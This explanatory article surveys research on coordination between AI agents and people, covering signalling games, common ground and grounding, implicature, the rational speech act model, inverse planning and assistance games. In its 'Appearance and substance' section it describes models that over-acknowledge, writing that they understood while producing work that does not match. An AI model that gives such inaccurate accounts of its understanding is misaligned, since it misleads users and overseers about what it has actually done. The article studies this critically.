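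2. If the game is still going, Bob names the animal or passes. A correct answer earns 10, a wrong one loses 10, and passing earns 0.5.

The light would be a perfect signal if the players had agreed on a code. There are two equally good codes, "on means cat" and "on means dog", and they have agreed on neither. If Alice uses one and Bob is equally likely to read the light by either, the average result of guessing is

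½ × 10 + ½ × (−10) = 0.

If Alice removes the wall, Bob can see the animal and name it, and the result is −5 + 10 = 5. If *q* is the probability that Bob reads the light as Alice means it, signalling earns 20*q* − 10, which is more than 5 only when *q* is above three-quarters. An unexplained light should also make Bob cautious, because passing is better for him unless he is at least 52.5% sure of the animal.

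The game shows why it matters how researchers pair agents. Self-play pairs an agent with a copy of itself, and cross-play pairs independently developed agents that have not practised together. Hayler and colleagues had five models write programs that covered both roles. The average score was 9.75 out of 10 when a program's Alice played with its own Bob, and −0.51 when she played with a Bob from another model's program. The models had built conflicting codes into their programs. Many programs paired "cat" with "on" because each comes first in its familiar pair ("cat and dog", "on and off"), while others read "off" and "on" as 0 and 1 and so paired "cat" with "off". Alphabetical order is no safer, since in German the dog (*Hund*) comes before the cat (*Katze*).

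Relying on names sometimes works. In a card game with two equally good codes worth 10 and a safe option worth 8, nearly all the programs matched A with 1 and C with 2, and they averaged 9.53 in cross-play. In another version of the game, where only the opposite code (A with 2 and C with 1) guarantees 10, the average fell to 6.48 because some programs chose that code for its payoff while others still matched A with 1 and C with 2.

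The researchers also had models play Cat and Dog one move at a time, instructing them to aim for a high cross-play score. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, as Alice, wrote in its trace that there was no inherent reason to prefer either code, but still used "on" for the cat. GPT-5.2, as Bob, took "on means dog" to be the natural reading. Grok 4.1 Fast and Qwen3-Max-Thinking did worse, turning the light on regardless of which animal they saw, so it carried no information. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B, played well, usually removing the wall as Alice and passing as Bob when they saw only a light.

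More reasoning had mixed effects. GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.23 at low effort to 0.86 at high effort, because the longer it reasoned, the more often it assumed a code that its partner would supposedly share. For three newer models, the researchers counted how often Alice removed the wall:

| Reasoning effort | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |
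| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |

The older GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 75% of cases, so newer models aren't reliably better at this either.

A model that always finds "on means cat" natural could earn 10 with a copy of itself, because the copy would find it natural too. Hayler and colleagues therefore told models that the other player was an identical instance of the same model. GPT-5.2 then removed the wall in about 5% of cases, down from about 75%, and nearly always turned the light on, whatever the animal. A Bob who guesses based on that light earns 0 on average. Identical instances may not settle on the same code, because they start from different texts, one about an animal and the other about a light. A model benefits from playing with a copy only if it correctly predicts what it would do in the other role.

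### Agreeing on principles in advance

Developers can't agree in advance on a code for every game their agents will play, but they could agree on how agents should treat codes in general. Hayler and colleagues wrote a short text for this purpose, called a coordination-friendly definition, and added it to every agent's instructions. Before acting, the agent checks whether its plan relies on a signal that an equivalent signal could replace, or on a division of roles that the players could just as well reverse. If so, it should look for a different plan.

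In Cat and Dog, this worked almost perfectly. Grok 4.1 Fast's average score when playing with itself rose from −0.75 to 5, and GPT-5.2's rose from 4.5 to 5. When the researchers paired Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 in every combination, each pair scored 5 in all five of its games. Worked examples of good play in other games didn't have this effect. Across nine games, the principles reduced Grok 4.1 Fast's rate of serious failures in six and GPT-5.2's in five.

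The principles can also make results worse. One of the nine games has a similar choice between signalling and revealing over ten rounds, so partners can establish a code early and use it for the rest of the game. Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 out of 100 in that game without the principles, but with them it revealed the answer every time and scored 50. In another game, two players have to cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it for too long, so one has to go first. The order is arbitrary, and the principles discourage arbitrary choices. With them, Grok 4.1 Fast's failure rate rose from 14% to 30%, as each player waited for the other to step onto the bridge.

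The programs benefited less. Their average cross-play score in Cat and Dog rose from −0.51 to 4.46, but in most other games the gap between self-play and cross-play scores stayed about the same.

### Aiming at what a partner knows

Alice and Bob know nothing about each other's habits. Partners usually know something about each other, and this changes which option each can expect the other to choose. In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of a model different occupations and the same four words in shuffled order. The copies won if they chose the same word. In one scenario, one copy was a tailor and the other a surgeon, and the words were "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches". Each copy's instructions also described what the other copy knew.

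| Who knows the other's occupation | Expected word | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Both | stitches | It fits both occupations |
| Only the tailor | scalpel | The surgeon can't aim at an unknown partner, but the tailor can aim at the surgeon |
| Neither | bicycle | It is the only word that has nothing to do with either occupation |

Level-k reasoning works well in the second case, where the surgeon's impulse is to choose "scalpel" and a level-1 tailor matches it. It does badly in the third case, because a tailor who imagines a partner picking a word from their own trade has no reason to choose "bicycle". Team reasoning can lead both players to "bicycle" if they look for a rule they can follow without knowing any occupations, such as choosing the odd one out. That isn't the only such rule. Two players who noticed that "stitches" links "fabric" with "scalpel" could also match, but the researchers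 would count their success as accidental.

Fourteen models each played 90 games, covering ten scenarios, the three states of knowledge and three versions of the instructions. The instructions asked for a bare answer, step-by-step reasoning, or reasoning about what the other player knew. When at least one player knew the other's occupation, Gemini 3.1 Pro converged on the expected word nearly every time. When only one player knew, most models converged on it in 20 to 30% of games. When neither knew, most succeeded in 10 to 30% of games if told to consider the other player's knowledge, and almost never otherwise. Without that instruction, even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled when neither player knew.

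In the second case, the better-informed player caused most of the failures. The tailor chose "fabric" or "stitches", as though the surgeon knew there was a tailor in the game. In the third case, players usually chose the word for their own occupation. In both cases, players mistakenly treated private knowledge as shared, as people also did when they judged De Freitas and colleagues' library cartoons. In some failed games, the models correctly described in their traces what both players knew, but still chose words that didn't match.

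These results provide little evidence about the best current systems, because Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only large frontier model in the sample. The others were twelve open models with 1 to 31 billion parameters and a light version of Gemini. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the scenarios and judged the reasoning traces, and nobody has formally checked its judgements against people's. No people played the game, so it is unclear how well they would do.

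### Matching people

Aharon and colleagues did compare models with people. They put the Amsterdam and Nottingham questions to more than 20 models, 90 times each, and shuffled the options. When told just to pick something, models agreed with one another far more than people did. When trying to match, they did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. Models from the same family agreed more than models from different families, as the gap between self-play and cross-play would suggest.

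In the Nottingham study, people trying to match overwhelmingly chose Saturday night from five times of the week, while the models split between two answers. When the options were to win champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing, people chose money and the models mostly chose chocolate. From a list of years that included 2000, models often chose 1979 because it was the only prime number. More reasoning didn't help GPT-oss-120B. After long reasoning, it often picked the first option on the list, even though the options had been shuffled and their order couldn't help players match.

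Models can also agree with one another on something no person would choose. When advised to choose the option most unlike the rest, models agreed more often on the prizes, but mainly because they converged on winning nothing.

To estimate how well people and models would coordinate with each other, the researchers mixed people's answers with those of GPT-oss-120B and drew pairs from the mixture. Agreement was lower than among people alone, by 0.54 in Amsterdam and 0.87 in Nottingham. In both cities, this drop was more than half of people's advantage over random choice. When the instructions placed the model in the same city as its partner and asked it to choose as a local would, the drops shrank to 0.09 in Amsterdam and 0.49 in Nottingham. Part of this improvement may have come from the new instructions' mention of a human partner. The standard instructions described the partner as another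 language model, which gave GPT-oss-120B no reason to aim at people's answers.

### When partners must do different things

Fixing the voucher bug required exactly one of the two parties to change their code, and the bug came back if both did. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) studies the same difficulty in groups of 2 to 17 players. Each player submits a number without seeing anyone else's, and the group wins when the numbers add up to a hidden target. The group has 15 rounds, and after each one all players get the same feedback, which is either the direction of the error or its exact size.

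Suppose three players learn that their total is 30 too low. If all three add 30, it will be 60 too high. They can each add 10, or one can add 30 while the others add nothing, but they have no way to agree on who does what.

People did well by correcting less than the full error. On average, their groups corrected about 0.77 of the reported error, while groups of models corrected about 1.39 times the error and so tended to swing from one side of the target to the other. With exact feedback, groups of two or three people needed 4.3 rounds on average, and the best model needed 5.0. But when feedback gave only the direction of the error, small groups of any one model beat people, who needed 9.3 rounds. In groups of ten or more with exact feedback, 19% of people kept the same number for a whole game, which left fewer players to coordinate. No model did this. People also got faster from one game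 to the next, while most models improved little or not at all.

The models in these games were DeepSeek-V3 and V3.1, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are well behind current models, so the gap may have changed. Maini and colleagues also showed that training can change the habit behind the gap. They rewarded another model, Qwen2.5-14B, for keeping its number when it gave a sensible reason. At first it changed its number nearly every round, but by the end of training it almost never did. Groups of versions from partway through training often solved the most games, because a group can't correct its total if no member changes its number.

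## How speakers use what the listener knows

If the developer and the agent can talk, neither has to guess which unit the other will use, but each still has to work out what the other's words mean. Suppose she writes "use the same unit as the basket". The agent has to know which file she calls the basket and whether she means the old version or the new one. She leaves these details out because she assumes the agent already knows them.

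Common ground is what the parties to a conversation take for granted together. By the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's definition, something is common ground if everyone accepts it for the purposes of the conversation, everyone believes that everyone accepts it, and so on. People can accept something that is false. Suppose a developer writes to an AI agent that the pricing function returns pounds, the agent agrees, and neither has noticed that a colleague changed it to pence. It is now common ground between them that the function returns pounds, but it isn't common knowledge, because nobody can know something false.

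The psychologist Herbert Clark asked what common ground rests on. *An agent-based model of the formation and evolution of common ground* (Ye, Jung and colleagues, 2026) summarises his answer with two people who sit together and watch a dark cloud approach. From the cloud, each can infer that rain is coming and that the other can see the cloud too. A conversation can also provide this kind of basis. In another of the paper's examples, Alice mentions a wall with a picture on it, Bob calls the picture "street art", and Alice says yes and carries on. Because she could have objected that it was graffiti but didn't, both can treat it as street art the next time they talk.

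### One turn at a time

Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, call the process of adding to common ground "grounding". They illustrate it with a recorded exchange between two people they call Alan and Barbara. Alan asks, stumbling a little, whether Barbara and her husband have a car. Barbara checks the question by asking "have a car?", Alan says "yeah", and she then answers "no".

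After his first turn, Alan has uttered a question but hasn't yet succeeded in asking it, because for all he knows, Barbara didn't notice that he spoke, didn't catch the words, or didn't understand them. She seems to have understood the first part of his question but heard the end without understanding it. By repeating the end, she shows him which part needs repair, and he repairs it by saying "yeah." She then answers "no," which also shows Alan that she has understood, because it is a sensible answer to his question.

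A fitting reply is good evidence that the listener understood, because it is hard to produce by accident. A reply can also reveal a misunderstanding, as in a Marx Brothers joke that Clark and Brennan use as an example. A woman asks Chico where she can get hold of him, and he says he doesn't know, because he is very ticklish. Listeners also give weaker evidence of understanding by saying "uh huh" or just continuing to pay attention.

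But "uh huh" is also an utterance that the speaker might have to confirm hearing, which could lead to endless confirmations like those in the electronic mail game. Clark and Brennan reply that a fitting next turn needs no separate confirmation, since it shows understanding while moving the conversation on. People also settle for believing, without being certain, that the listener has understood well enough for current purposes. This resembles the probability threshold for switching to pence. Higher stakes call for better evidence. When British telephone operators read out a number, for instance, callers repeated it back more than 70% of the time.

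If no response comes, the speaker has to decide what the silence means. Ye and colleagues simulated a population whose members pass information in pairs. Common ground collapsed, leaving members with largely unrelated ideas of what everyone took for granted, when there were many alternatives to talk about and senders often missed the response and took silence for acceptance.

Clark and Brennan argue that people try to minimise the combined work of speaker and listener, not just the speaker's share. A speaker may therefore offer a rough description and let the listener improve it. One person describing an abstract figure said "the person ice skating that has two arms?", in a questioning tone that invited the partner to suggest something better. The method that takes the least effort depends on the medium. A nod takes almost no effort face to face, but a typed "okay" is harder to time and may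 interrupt the other person. When changing speakers takes a lot of effort, as it does by email, people try to do more in each turn.

Barbara could ask for a repair only because she noticed she hadn't understood. *Conversation and the evolution of metacognition* argues that conversation depends heavily on monitoring one's own thinking in this way, and that the demands of conversation help explain why humans evolved this ability.

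### Meaning more than the words

The philosopher Paul Grice argued that understanding a speaker means recognising what the speaker intends the listener to think. Listeners can do this because they assume that speakers are trying to cooperate. Grice expressed this assumption as four maxims. Roughly, speakers should give as much information as the listener needs and no more (Quantity), say only what they have reason to think true (Quality), be relevant (Relation) and be clear (Manner). *Theory of Mind in Action* (Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2025) uses these maxims to classify unclear instructions.

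Suppose the developer asks whether vouchers and gift cards both work, and the agent replies that vouchers do. A cooperative agent that knew both worked would have said "yes", so she infers that gift cards don't work or that the agent doesn't know. Grice called such an unstated conclusion an implicature. It is only as reliable as her model of the agent, since the agent may have overlooked half the question.

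The rational speech act model, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, turns this reasoning into arithmetic. Suppose a speaker is describing one of three faces. One has glasses, one has glasses and a hat, and one has neither. The speaker may say only "glasses" or "hat", and the listener has to work out which face the speaker means. Write *f* for a face, *w* for a word, and *P*(*f*) for how likely the listener thought each face was beforehand. *T*(*w*, *f*) is 1 if the word is true of the face and 0 if it is not. The model has three equations:

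*L*₀(*f* | *w*) ∝ *T*(*w*, *f*) × *P*(*f*)

*S*₁(*w* | *f*) ∝ *L*₀(*f* | *w*)

*L*₁(*f* | *w*) ∝ *S*₁(*w* | *f*) × *P*(*f*)

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", so the results must still be scaled to add up to 1. *L*₀ is a literal listener, who only rules out the faces that the word doesn't fit. *S*₁ is a speaker who chooses each word in proportion to how well it would lead the literal listener to the right face. *L*₁ is a listener who infers from the word what such a speaker probably meant.

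If all three faces are equally likely beforehand, the calculation for "glasses" runs as follows:

1. The literal listener rules out the face with neither. The other two get 1/2 each.
2. A speaker who means the face with only glasses has one true word available, and says "glasses" with probability 1.
3. A speaker who means the face with both could say "glasses", which gives the literal listener a 1/2 chance of choosing the right face, or "hat", which makes it certain. The two words are in the proportion 1 to 2, so the speaker says "glasses" with probability 1/3.
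4. The second listener compares 1 with 1/3. The face with only glasses gets 1/(1 + 1/3) = 3/4, and the face with both gets 1/4.

The word "glasses" therefore suggests "and no hat", although that isn't part of its meaning. Some of the increase from 1/2 to 3/4 doesn't depend on the speaker being helpful. If the speaker picked at random among the true words, the listener would still reach 2/3, because a speaker who meant the face with both glasses and a hat would have said "hat" half the time.

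This is close to level-k reasoning, but it starts from the literal meanings of words, which both parties already share, instead of from an impulse that each has to imagine. If a speaker plans for the second listener, and a third listener allows for that, the probability rises to 5/6, and another round raises it to 7/8. In this example, the first round of thinking about the other person raises the probability as much as all later rounds combined.

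The result also depends on what the listener believes the speaker can see. If a cropped picture hides the hats from the speaker, and the listener knows this, "glasses" gives the listener no evidence about hats and the probability goes back to 1/2. Common ground can change *P*(*f*). If the two have just been talking about the man in the hat, the listener may start out expecting him.

### Both partners matter

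If speaking and listening both involve modelling the other person, communication should depend on both people's abilities. Markiewicz, Rahman and colleagues (2023), in *It Is Not All About You*, tested this with 175 pairs of strangers, who talked over video calls with their cameras off. One player saw four odd symbols. The other saw six columns of symbols, only one of which contained all four. The first player described the symbols, the second found the column and read out the order in which it listed them, and the first had to click on them in that order before time ran out. On another day, each player took an intelligence test and a theory-of-mind test, which asked what the characters in a short film were thinking and feeling.

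Both players' theory-of-mind scores predicted how often the pair clicked in the wrong order, but their intelligence scores did not. After adjusting for intelligence, pairs in which both players scored above the median on theory of mind made this mistake in 9.8% of trials, compared with 14.0% for pairs in which neither did. But the two theory-of-mind scores together explained only 5.4% of the variation in mistakes, and they did not predict how often pairs succeeded. A trial could fail without this mistake, because pairs ran out of time in about two-fifths of trials. The study is correlational, so it doesn't show that better theory of mind reduced mistakes.

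Asking for clarification may be part of the link between theory of mind and communication. Sidera, Perpiñà and colleagues (2016) had 46 children aged six to ten build models in pairs, and found that several theory-of-mind skills were related to how the children requested clarification and gave information.

### Do language models ask?

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-3.5 with people who were teaching, comforting or asking for a donation in written conversations. GPT-3.5 was given each conversation up to one of the person's turns and wrote that turn itself. On average, its turns were 77.5% less likely than the person's to contain a clarifying question, a follow-up question or a plain acknowledgement. In one lesson, a student claimed to be the leader of the class, "like the president or mayor". The teacher asked whether that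 meant a head girl, while GPT-3.5 congratulated the student on the big responsibility.

GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but the study also examined how developers train models. It concluded that preference training, which rewards the kinds of replies people prefer, makes such acts rarer. For one pair of Mistral models in the comforting conversations, though, follow-up questions fell from 20% to 16% of turns after preference training, while acknowledgements rose from 12% to 19%. Different instructions were enough to make GPT-3.5 ask follow-up questions in 42% of its turns, compared with 28% for the human supporters.

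*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) compares real conversations between people and OpenAI's models with conversations in which a person played the assistant. It uses a language model to label the turns.

| Share of turns | Model as assistant | Person as assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant clarifies | 2% | 2% |
| Assistant answers more than the user asked | 45% | 5% |
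| User clarifies | 6% | 3% |
| User corrects or rewords a request | 23% | 7% |

Shaikh and colleagues report that people clarify three times as often as models, based on comparing users with assistants in the same conversations. Human assistants didn't clarify any more often than models did, but their users had less to correct, either because their requests were clearer or because the assistants asked at better moments. The researchers warn that differences between the collections of conversations make them difficult to compare. They also found that misunderstandings tend to continue. In one collection, a user's turn had a 12% chance of addressing a misunderstanding at the outset, and a 30% chance right after another such turn.

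Guessing what the user wants and letting them correct the result may take the least joint effort, because a model can write a full answer in seconds and a question requires another turn from the user. Long answers also fit Clark and Brennan's point that people do more in each turn when changing speakers takes a lot of effort. But guessing works only if the user notices any mistake and can fix it easily. Someone who asked for a funny poem and got a sad one will notice immediately, but a developer whose new code subtracts pounds from pence may not find out until a customer complains.

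A good assistant has to choose when to ask a question. Shaikh and colleagues built a test from about 1,800 real requests, only some of which call for a question, and most leading models of early 2025 did poorly on it.

### Working from incomplete instructions

Saad and colleagues studied what agents do when they can't ask. In their game, a simulated person wants a gem behind locked doors, walks towards it, and gives the agent an instruction. In one case, the person stops beside a red door and says "Can you get the red key?", but a yellow door stands between the red one and the gem. A helpful agent brings both keys. To do this, it has to combine the words with what it can infer from the person's movements.

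The researchers compared three models with 52 students on 20 such problems. The table shows how often each identified the person's goal.

| | Two worked problems | Seven worked examples and extra rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60% | 80% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 5% | 30% |
| Students | 80% | not tested |

Saad and colleagues conclude that the two better models perform comparably to people. That is true only in the right-hand column, where the models had more help than the students. Also, with 20 problems, the difference between 80% and 85% is one problem.

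The models also had to classify each instruction as clear or unclear. GPT-4o identified all 12 of the unclear instructions among the 20. But judging by its scores, it called every instruction unclear when given two worked examples, and even with seven it misjudged five of the eight clear ones. An agent that asked a question every time it judged an instruction unclear would be exhausting to work with. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may well do better.

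### Shorter names for familiar things

Partners who keep talking about the same things need fewer and fewer words. In one of Markiewicz and colleagues' transcripts, a player describes a symbol as "not dissimilar to a euro sign" but pointing towards the bottom left. In another, the description is just "that euro sign from before". Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs measured this in 1986 with pairs who repeatedly arranged the same abstract figures. The person giving directions used about 41 words per figure in the first round and about 8 in the sixth. The short names work because both partners remember agreeing on them, and a newcomer would find many of them baffling.

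In *Talk Less, Interact Better* (2024), Yilun Hua and Yoav Artzi gave a similar task to language models that can process images. Some models could follow a partner whose descriptions got shorter, but none shortened their own without heavy prompting, and even then only some did. These models are now about two years old, but the result still shows that understanding a partner's shorthand and producing one's own are separate skills.

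### Appearance and substance

One objection to treating an agent's replies as grounding is that it can write "Understood, all amounts in pence" and then produce code that works in pounds. A language model learns from text in which people who write "I see" usually do understand, so it can produce the phrase whether or not there is any corresponding understanding. Shaikh and colleagues found that the models in their 2025 study acknowledged too much, and warned that this gives users a false sense of being understood.

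Some philosophical accounts of reference make the objection stronger. Pafla, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Common Ground*, argue that people settle what their words refer to by negotiating with one another as embodied participants in the world they describe. On this view, a system that had only read about the world would lack something common ground requires, even if its replies sounded natural. A coding agent is a less clear case because it works on the same project as the developer. It can open the file she mentions, run it, and find that what she said about it is wrong.

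One can reply that people can't inspect each other's understanding either. Alan has to judge Barbara's from what she does next, and the developer can judge the agent's in the same way. She can see whether it asks when two readings of her request would lead to different code, whether it still follows today's correction in the file it writes tomorrow, and whether their parts of the work fit together. Stock phrases don't help with any of this, just as clear announcements failed to prevent clashes in Khatua and colleagues' experiment.

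The reply is convincing as long as it relies on repair and later success as evidence. Counting acknowledgements is not enough, since a model can produce any number of them. Success can also mislead, because an agent can get the vouchers right just by following the style guide. The agent can't rely on the guide when the developer writes "do refunds the same way" and the guide doesn't mention refunds.

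## Inferring a partner's goals and beliefs from what they do

"Do refunds the same way" is ambiguous, but the agent can also watch what the developer does. If she opens the refund code and starts changing pounds to pence, she probably wants pence there too. Actions are evidence about goals because people mostly choose actions that serve their goals. Inverse planning calculates which goals would have made an observed action a sensible choice, reversing ordinary planning, which finds a good action for a given goal.

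Suppose a robot is helping a cook who is making either soup or salad, and it considers the two equally likely. The pot is in the left-hand cupboard and the salad bowl is in the right-hand one. The cook walks to the left. A cook who wanted soup would do this with probability 0.8, and a cook who wanted salad would do it with probability 0.3, because the olive oil is on the left too. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each goal by the likelihood of the action given that goal, then divides by the total:

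*P*(soup | left) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.40 / 0.55 ≈ 0.73

The robot can chop onions for soup, wash lettuce for salad, or wipe the counter. Preparing the right ingredient scores 1, preparing the wrong one scores −1, and wiping always scores 0.2. Before the cook moves, soup and salad are equally likely, so preparing either ingredient is worth 0 on average and the robot should wipe. After the cook moves, the probability of soup is 0.73 and chopping is worth about 0.45, so the robot should chop. If the wrong ingredient scored −3, chopping would be worth about −0.09, and the robot should keep wiping until it has seen more. A second, independent clue of the same strength would then raise the probability of soup to 0.88 and the value of chopping to about 0.5.

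The likelihoods come from a model of how the cook chooses. A common assumption is that she is noisily rational, which means that she is more likely to take an action the better it serves her goal, but sometimes takes a worse one:

*P*(action | goal) ∝ exp(*λ* × value of the action for that goal)

The number *λ* measures how reliably a cook picks the better action. If *λ* is 0, she acts at random and her actions reveal nothing about her goal. As *λ* grows, the probability that she picks the better action approaches 1. With *λ* = 1, a cook who wants soup goes left with probability 0.8 if going left is worth about 1.4 more to her than going right.

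The same method can recover beliefs. Suppose the robot washed the pot while the cook was out and put it in the right-hand cupboard, and she comes back and walks left. If the robot assumes she knows where the pot is, walking left looks like a poor way to start making soup. If the likelihood of going left is, say, 0.1 for soup and still 0.3 for salad, the probability of soup falls to 0.25 and the robot washes lettuce. But if the robot assigns a 0.9 probability to her not knowing that it moved the pot, the likelihood of going left for soup is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. The probability of soup is then 0.73/1.03, or about 0.71. Nearly all of that comes from the case where she wants soup and expects to find the pot on the left, so the robot should hand her the pot.

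### When the partner models back

So far the cook has ignored the robot, but she might instead wait to see what it prepares and cook that. The robot then has to predict how she will respond to its actions, which depends on what she thinks it is doing.

A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a series of choices by someone who can't see the full state of the world and keeps probabilities over what it might be. In 2005 Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi extended this to the interactive POMDP, in which the hidden state includes a model of the other agent. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) defines these states one level at a time:

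*IS*₀ = *S*

*IS*ₖ = *S* × *M*ₖ₋₁

*S* is the set of physical states, *M*ₖ₋₁ is the set of possible models of the other agent one level down, and × pairs every state with every model. At level 0, the robot assigns probabilities only to where things are in the kitchen. At level 1, it also assigns probabilities to what the cook wants and believes about the kitchen. At level 2, it models the cook as also working out what the robot is trying to do. The robot's actions can change the cook's beliefs only through what she sees.

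Each level multiplies the number of planning problems. If the robot considers ten versions of the cook, it has ten extra problems to solve at level 1. If each of those cooks considers ten versions of the robot, level 2 adds a hundred more, and level 3 adds a thousand. Ten is also a drastic simplification, because a belief is a set of probabilities that can vary continuously. The nesting could go on forever, and Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi explain in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (2011) that only approximate solutions are computable in general. So they define a version that stops at a fixed level.

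*Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) keeps the computation manageable by assuming that the other agent can see the whole situation when predicting what it will do. The time needed for those predictions then grows only in proportion to the number of levels of nested reasoning and the number of steps planned ahead. But this assumption would fail with a cook who doesn't know that the pot has moved.

There are reasons to stop early besides saving computation. In the example of the face with glasses, the first round of reasoning about the other person helped as much as all later rounds combined. People also struggle with deeply nested reasoning about what others think, so a robot that reasoned ten levels deep would be assuming its partners reason more deeply than people do.

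### Assistance games

A cook who knows that a robot is learning from her can make her actions easier to interpret. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes this situation as a game, now usually called an assistance game. A person and a robot act in the same world, see each other's actions and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what the reward depends on. The robot therefore has a reason to learn what she wants, and she has a reason to teach it. The robot aims to satisfy her desires without adopting them as its own, so if it infers that she wants coffee, it aims for her to have coffee.

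In one of their examples, a person makes two office items and a robot then makes many more. Each paperclip is worth *θ* and each staple is worth 1 − *θ*, where *θ* is between 0 and 1 and the robot initially considers every value equally likely. The person can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot can make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose *θ* is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples, and the robot assumes that she just makes whatever is worth most.

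| She makes | Worth | The robot then makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.0 | 51.00 |

If the person makes two staples, the robot can infer only that *θ* is below a half, so its average estimate is 0.25 and it makes only staples. If she makes one of each, the robot infers that she is indifferent, which is slightly wrong but leads to a much better decision. She gives up 0.02 and gains about 4.

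If her favourite item is worth *v*, making two of it leads to a total value of 92*v*, and making one of each leads to 51. She should therefore make one of each whenever *v* is below 51/92, or about 0.55, while someone who ignored the robot would do so only when *v* is exactly 0.5. A robot that knows she follows this rule still does best by responding to one of each with 50 of each, so the two strategies form an equilibrium.

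Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated people steering a robot around a grid with several valuable places. An efficient demonstration goes straight to the best place and stays there, so the robot learns little about the others. A teaching demonstration visits more of the valuable places. Across 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences, robots that learned from teaching demonstrations made better decisions afterwards than robots that learned from efficient ones.

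All of this depends on the robot's model of the person. When the researchers varied *λ*, the robot did best with an intermediate value. If it expected her to act almost at random, it learned nothing from her actions. If it expected her to act perfectly, it predicted the same path for many different preferences, so she couldn't show which was hers.

The robot can also be wrong about whether she is teaching. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) compares a literal person, who acts without trying to teach, with a pedagogic one, who tries to. It proves that in any game with shared rewards, a pedagogic person with a robot that expects a literal one does at least as well as a literal person with a robot that expects teaching. A robot that expects a literal person is the best partner for one, so replacing it with a robot that expects teaching can't raise their score. The pedagogic person chooses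 her best response to the robot that expects a literal person, so replacing the literal person with her can't lower the score. Missing a hint therefore does no more harm than seeing one that isn't there. A listener makes the second mistake by taking "glasses" to mean "glasses and no hat" when the speaker never thought about the hat.

Assistance games take a lot of computation to solve because the person's best way to teach and the robot's best way to interpret the teaching depend on each other. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a method that needs exponentially less computation and doesn't require the person to be fully rational. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) cuts off the back-and-forth reasoning after a few steps and shows that this still gives an exact solution for a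 class of games in which one step can resolve the robot's uncertainty. But an optimal solution prescribes a strategy for both players, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the person can't be programmed to follow theirs.

### Learning to cook with people

Researchers can use recordings to learn how people behave instead of assuming it. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) did this with a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, which has since become a standard test. Two cooks share a kitchen, put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup and serve as many bowls as they can.

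The agents are small neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network so that it more often takes actions that lead to reward. Some practised with copies of themselves and others with a population of agents. A third group practised with a network that the researchers had trained to copy people's moves. The researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen. They used half of the games to train this network and the other half to train a separate imitation for testing.

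Sixty people then played in five kitchens, each with one type of agent. The agents that had practised with the imitation scored higher than the other two types in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the remaining two. In a ring-shaped kitchen, agents trained with copies expected everyone to walk in one direction and kept colliding with people until the people gave way.

This result supports training for human partners, but it doesn't show that the trained agents used a model of their partner, because the imitation was only a practice partner. Carroll and colleagues also tested a planner that consulted a model of its partner during the game. It did well in simulation when the model was exactly right, but got stuck in loops when its partner was a different imitation of human play. They also suggested another explanation for their main result, that the imitation was erratic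 and may simply have led agents into a wider range of situations. They thought this unlikely, but proposed training one agent on arbitrary kitchens as a check.

### Agents with partner models

*Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues, 2025) gives an agent an explicit model of its partner. In active inference, agents choose actions that they expect to bring preferred outcomes and reduce uncertainty. The agent tracks its own beliefs separately from what it thinks the other agent believes. For each action the other might take, it works out how the other's beliefs would change, which of its own actions would then be best, and what each of them would see next. It drops unlikely branches to reduce computation.

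Pitliya and colleagues tested partner models on a grid of nine squares, where two agents in opposite corners had to swap places. Without partner models, both headed through the centre and got permanently stuck. When one had a partner model, it predicted the other's route and went around. In a second task, both agents knew where one apple was. The agent with a partner model left that apple to its partner and found a different one. These are small demonstrations, and only one agent ever modelled its partner, so they didn't test what happens when both agents try to give way.

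Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, replace much of this planning with learning. Their method works as follows:

1. Train ten varied partners, and group together those that play well with one another.
2. Train one specialist agent to work with each group.
3. Train a network for each group that predicts what its members intend to do next, such as picking up an onion, and one general network that predicts this for partners from every group.
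4. During a game, find the group whose predictions are closest to the general network's predictions for the new partner, and use that group's specialist.

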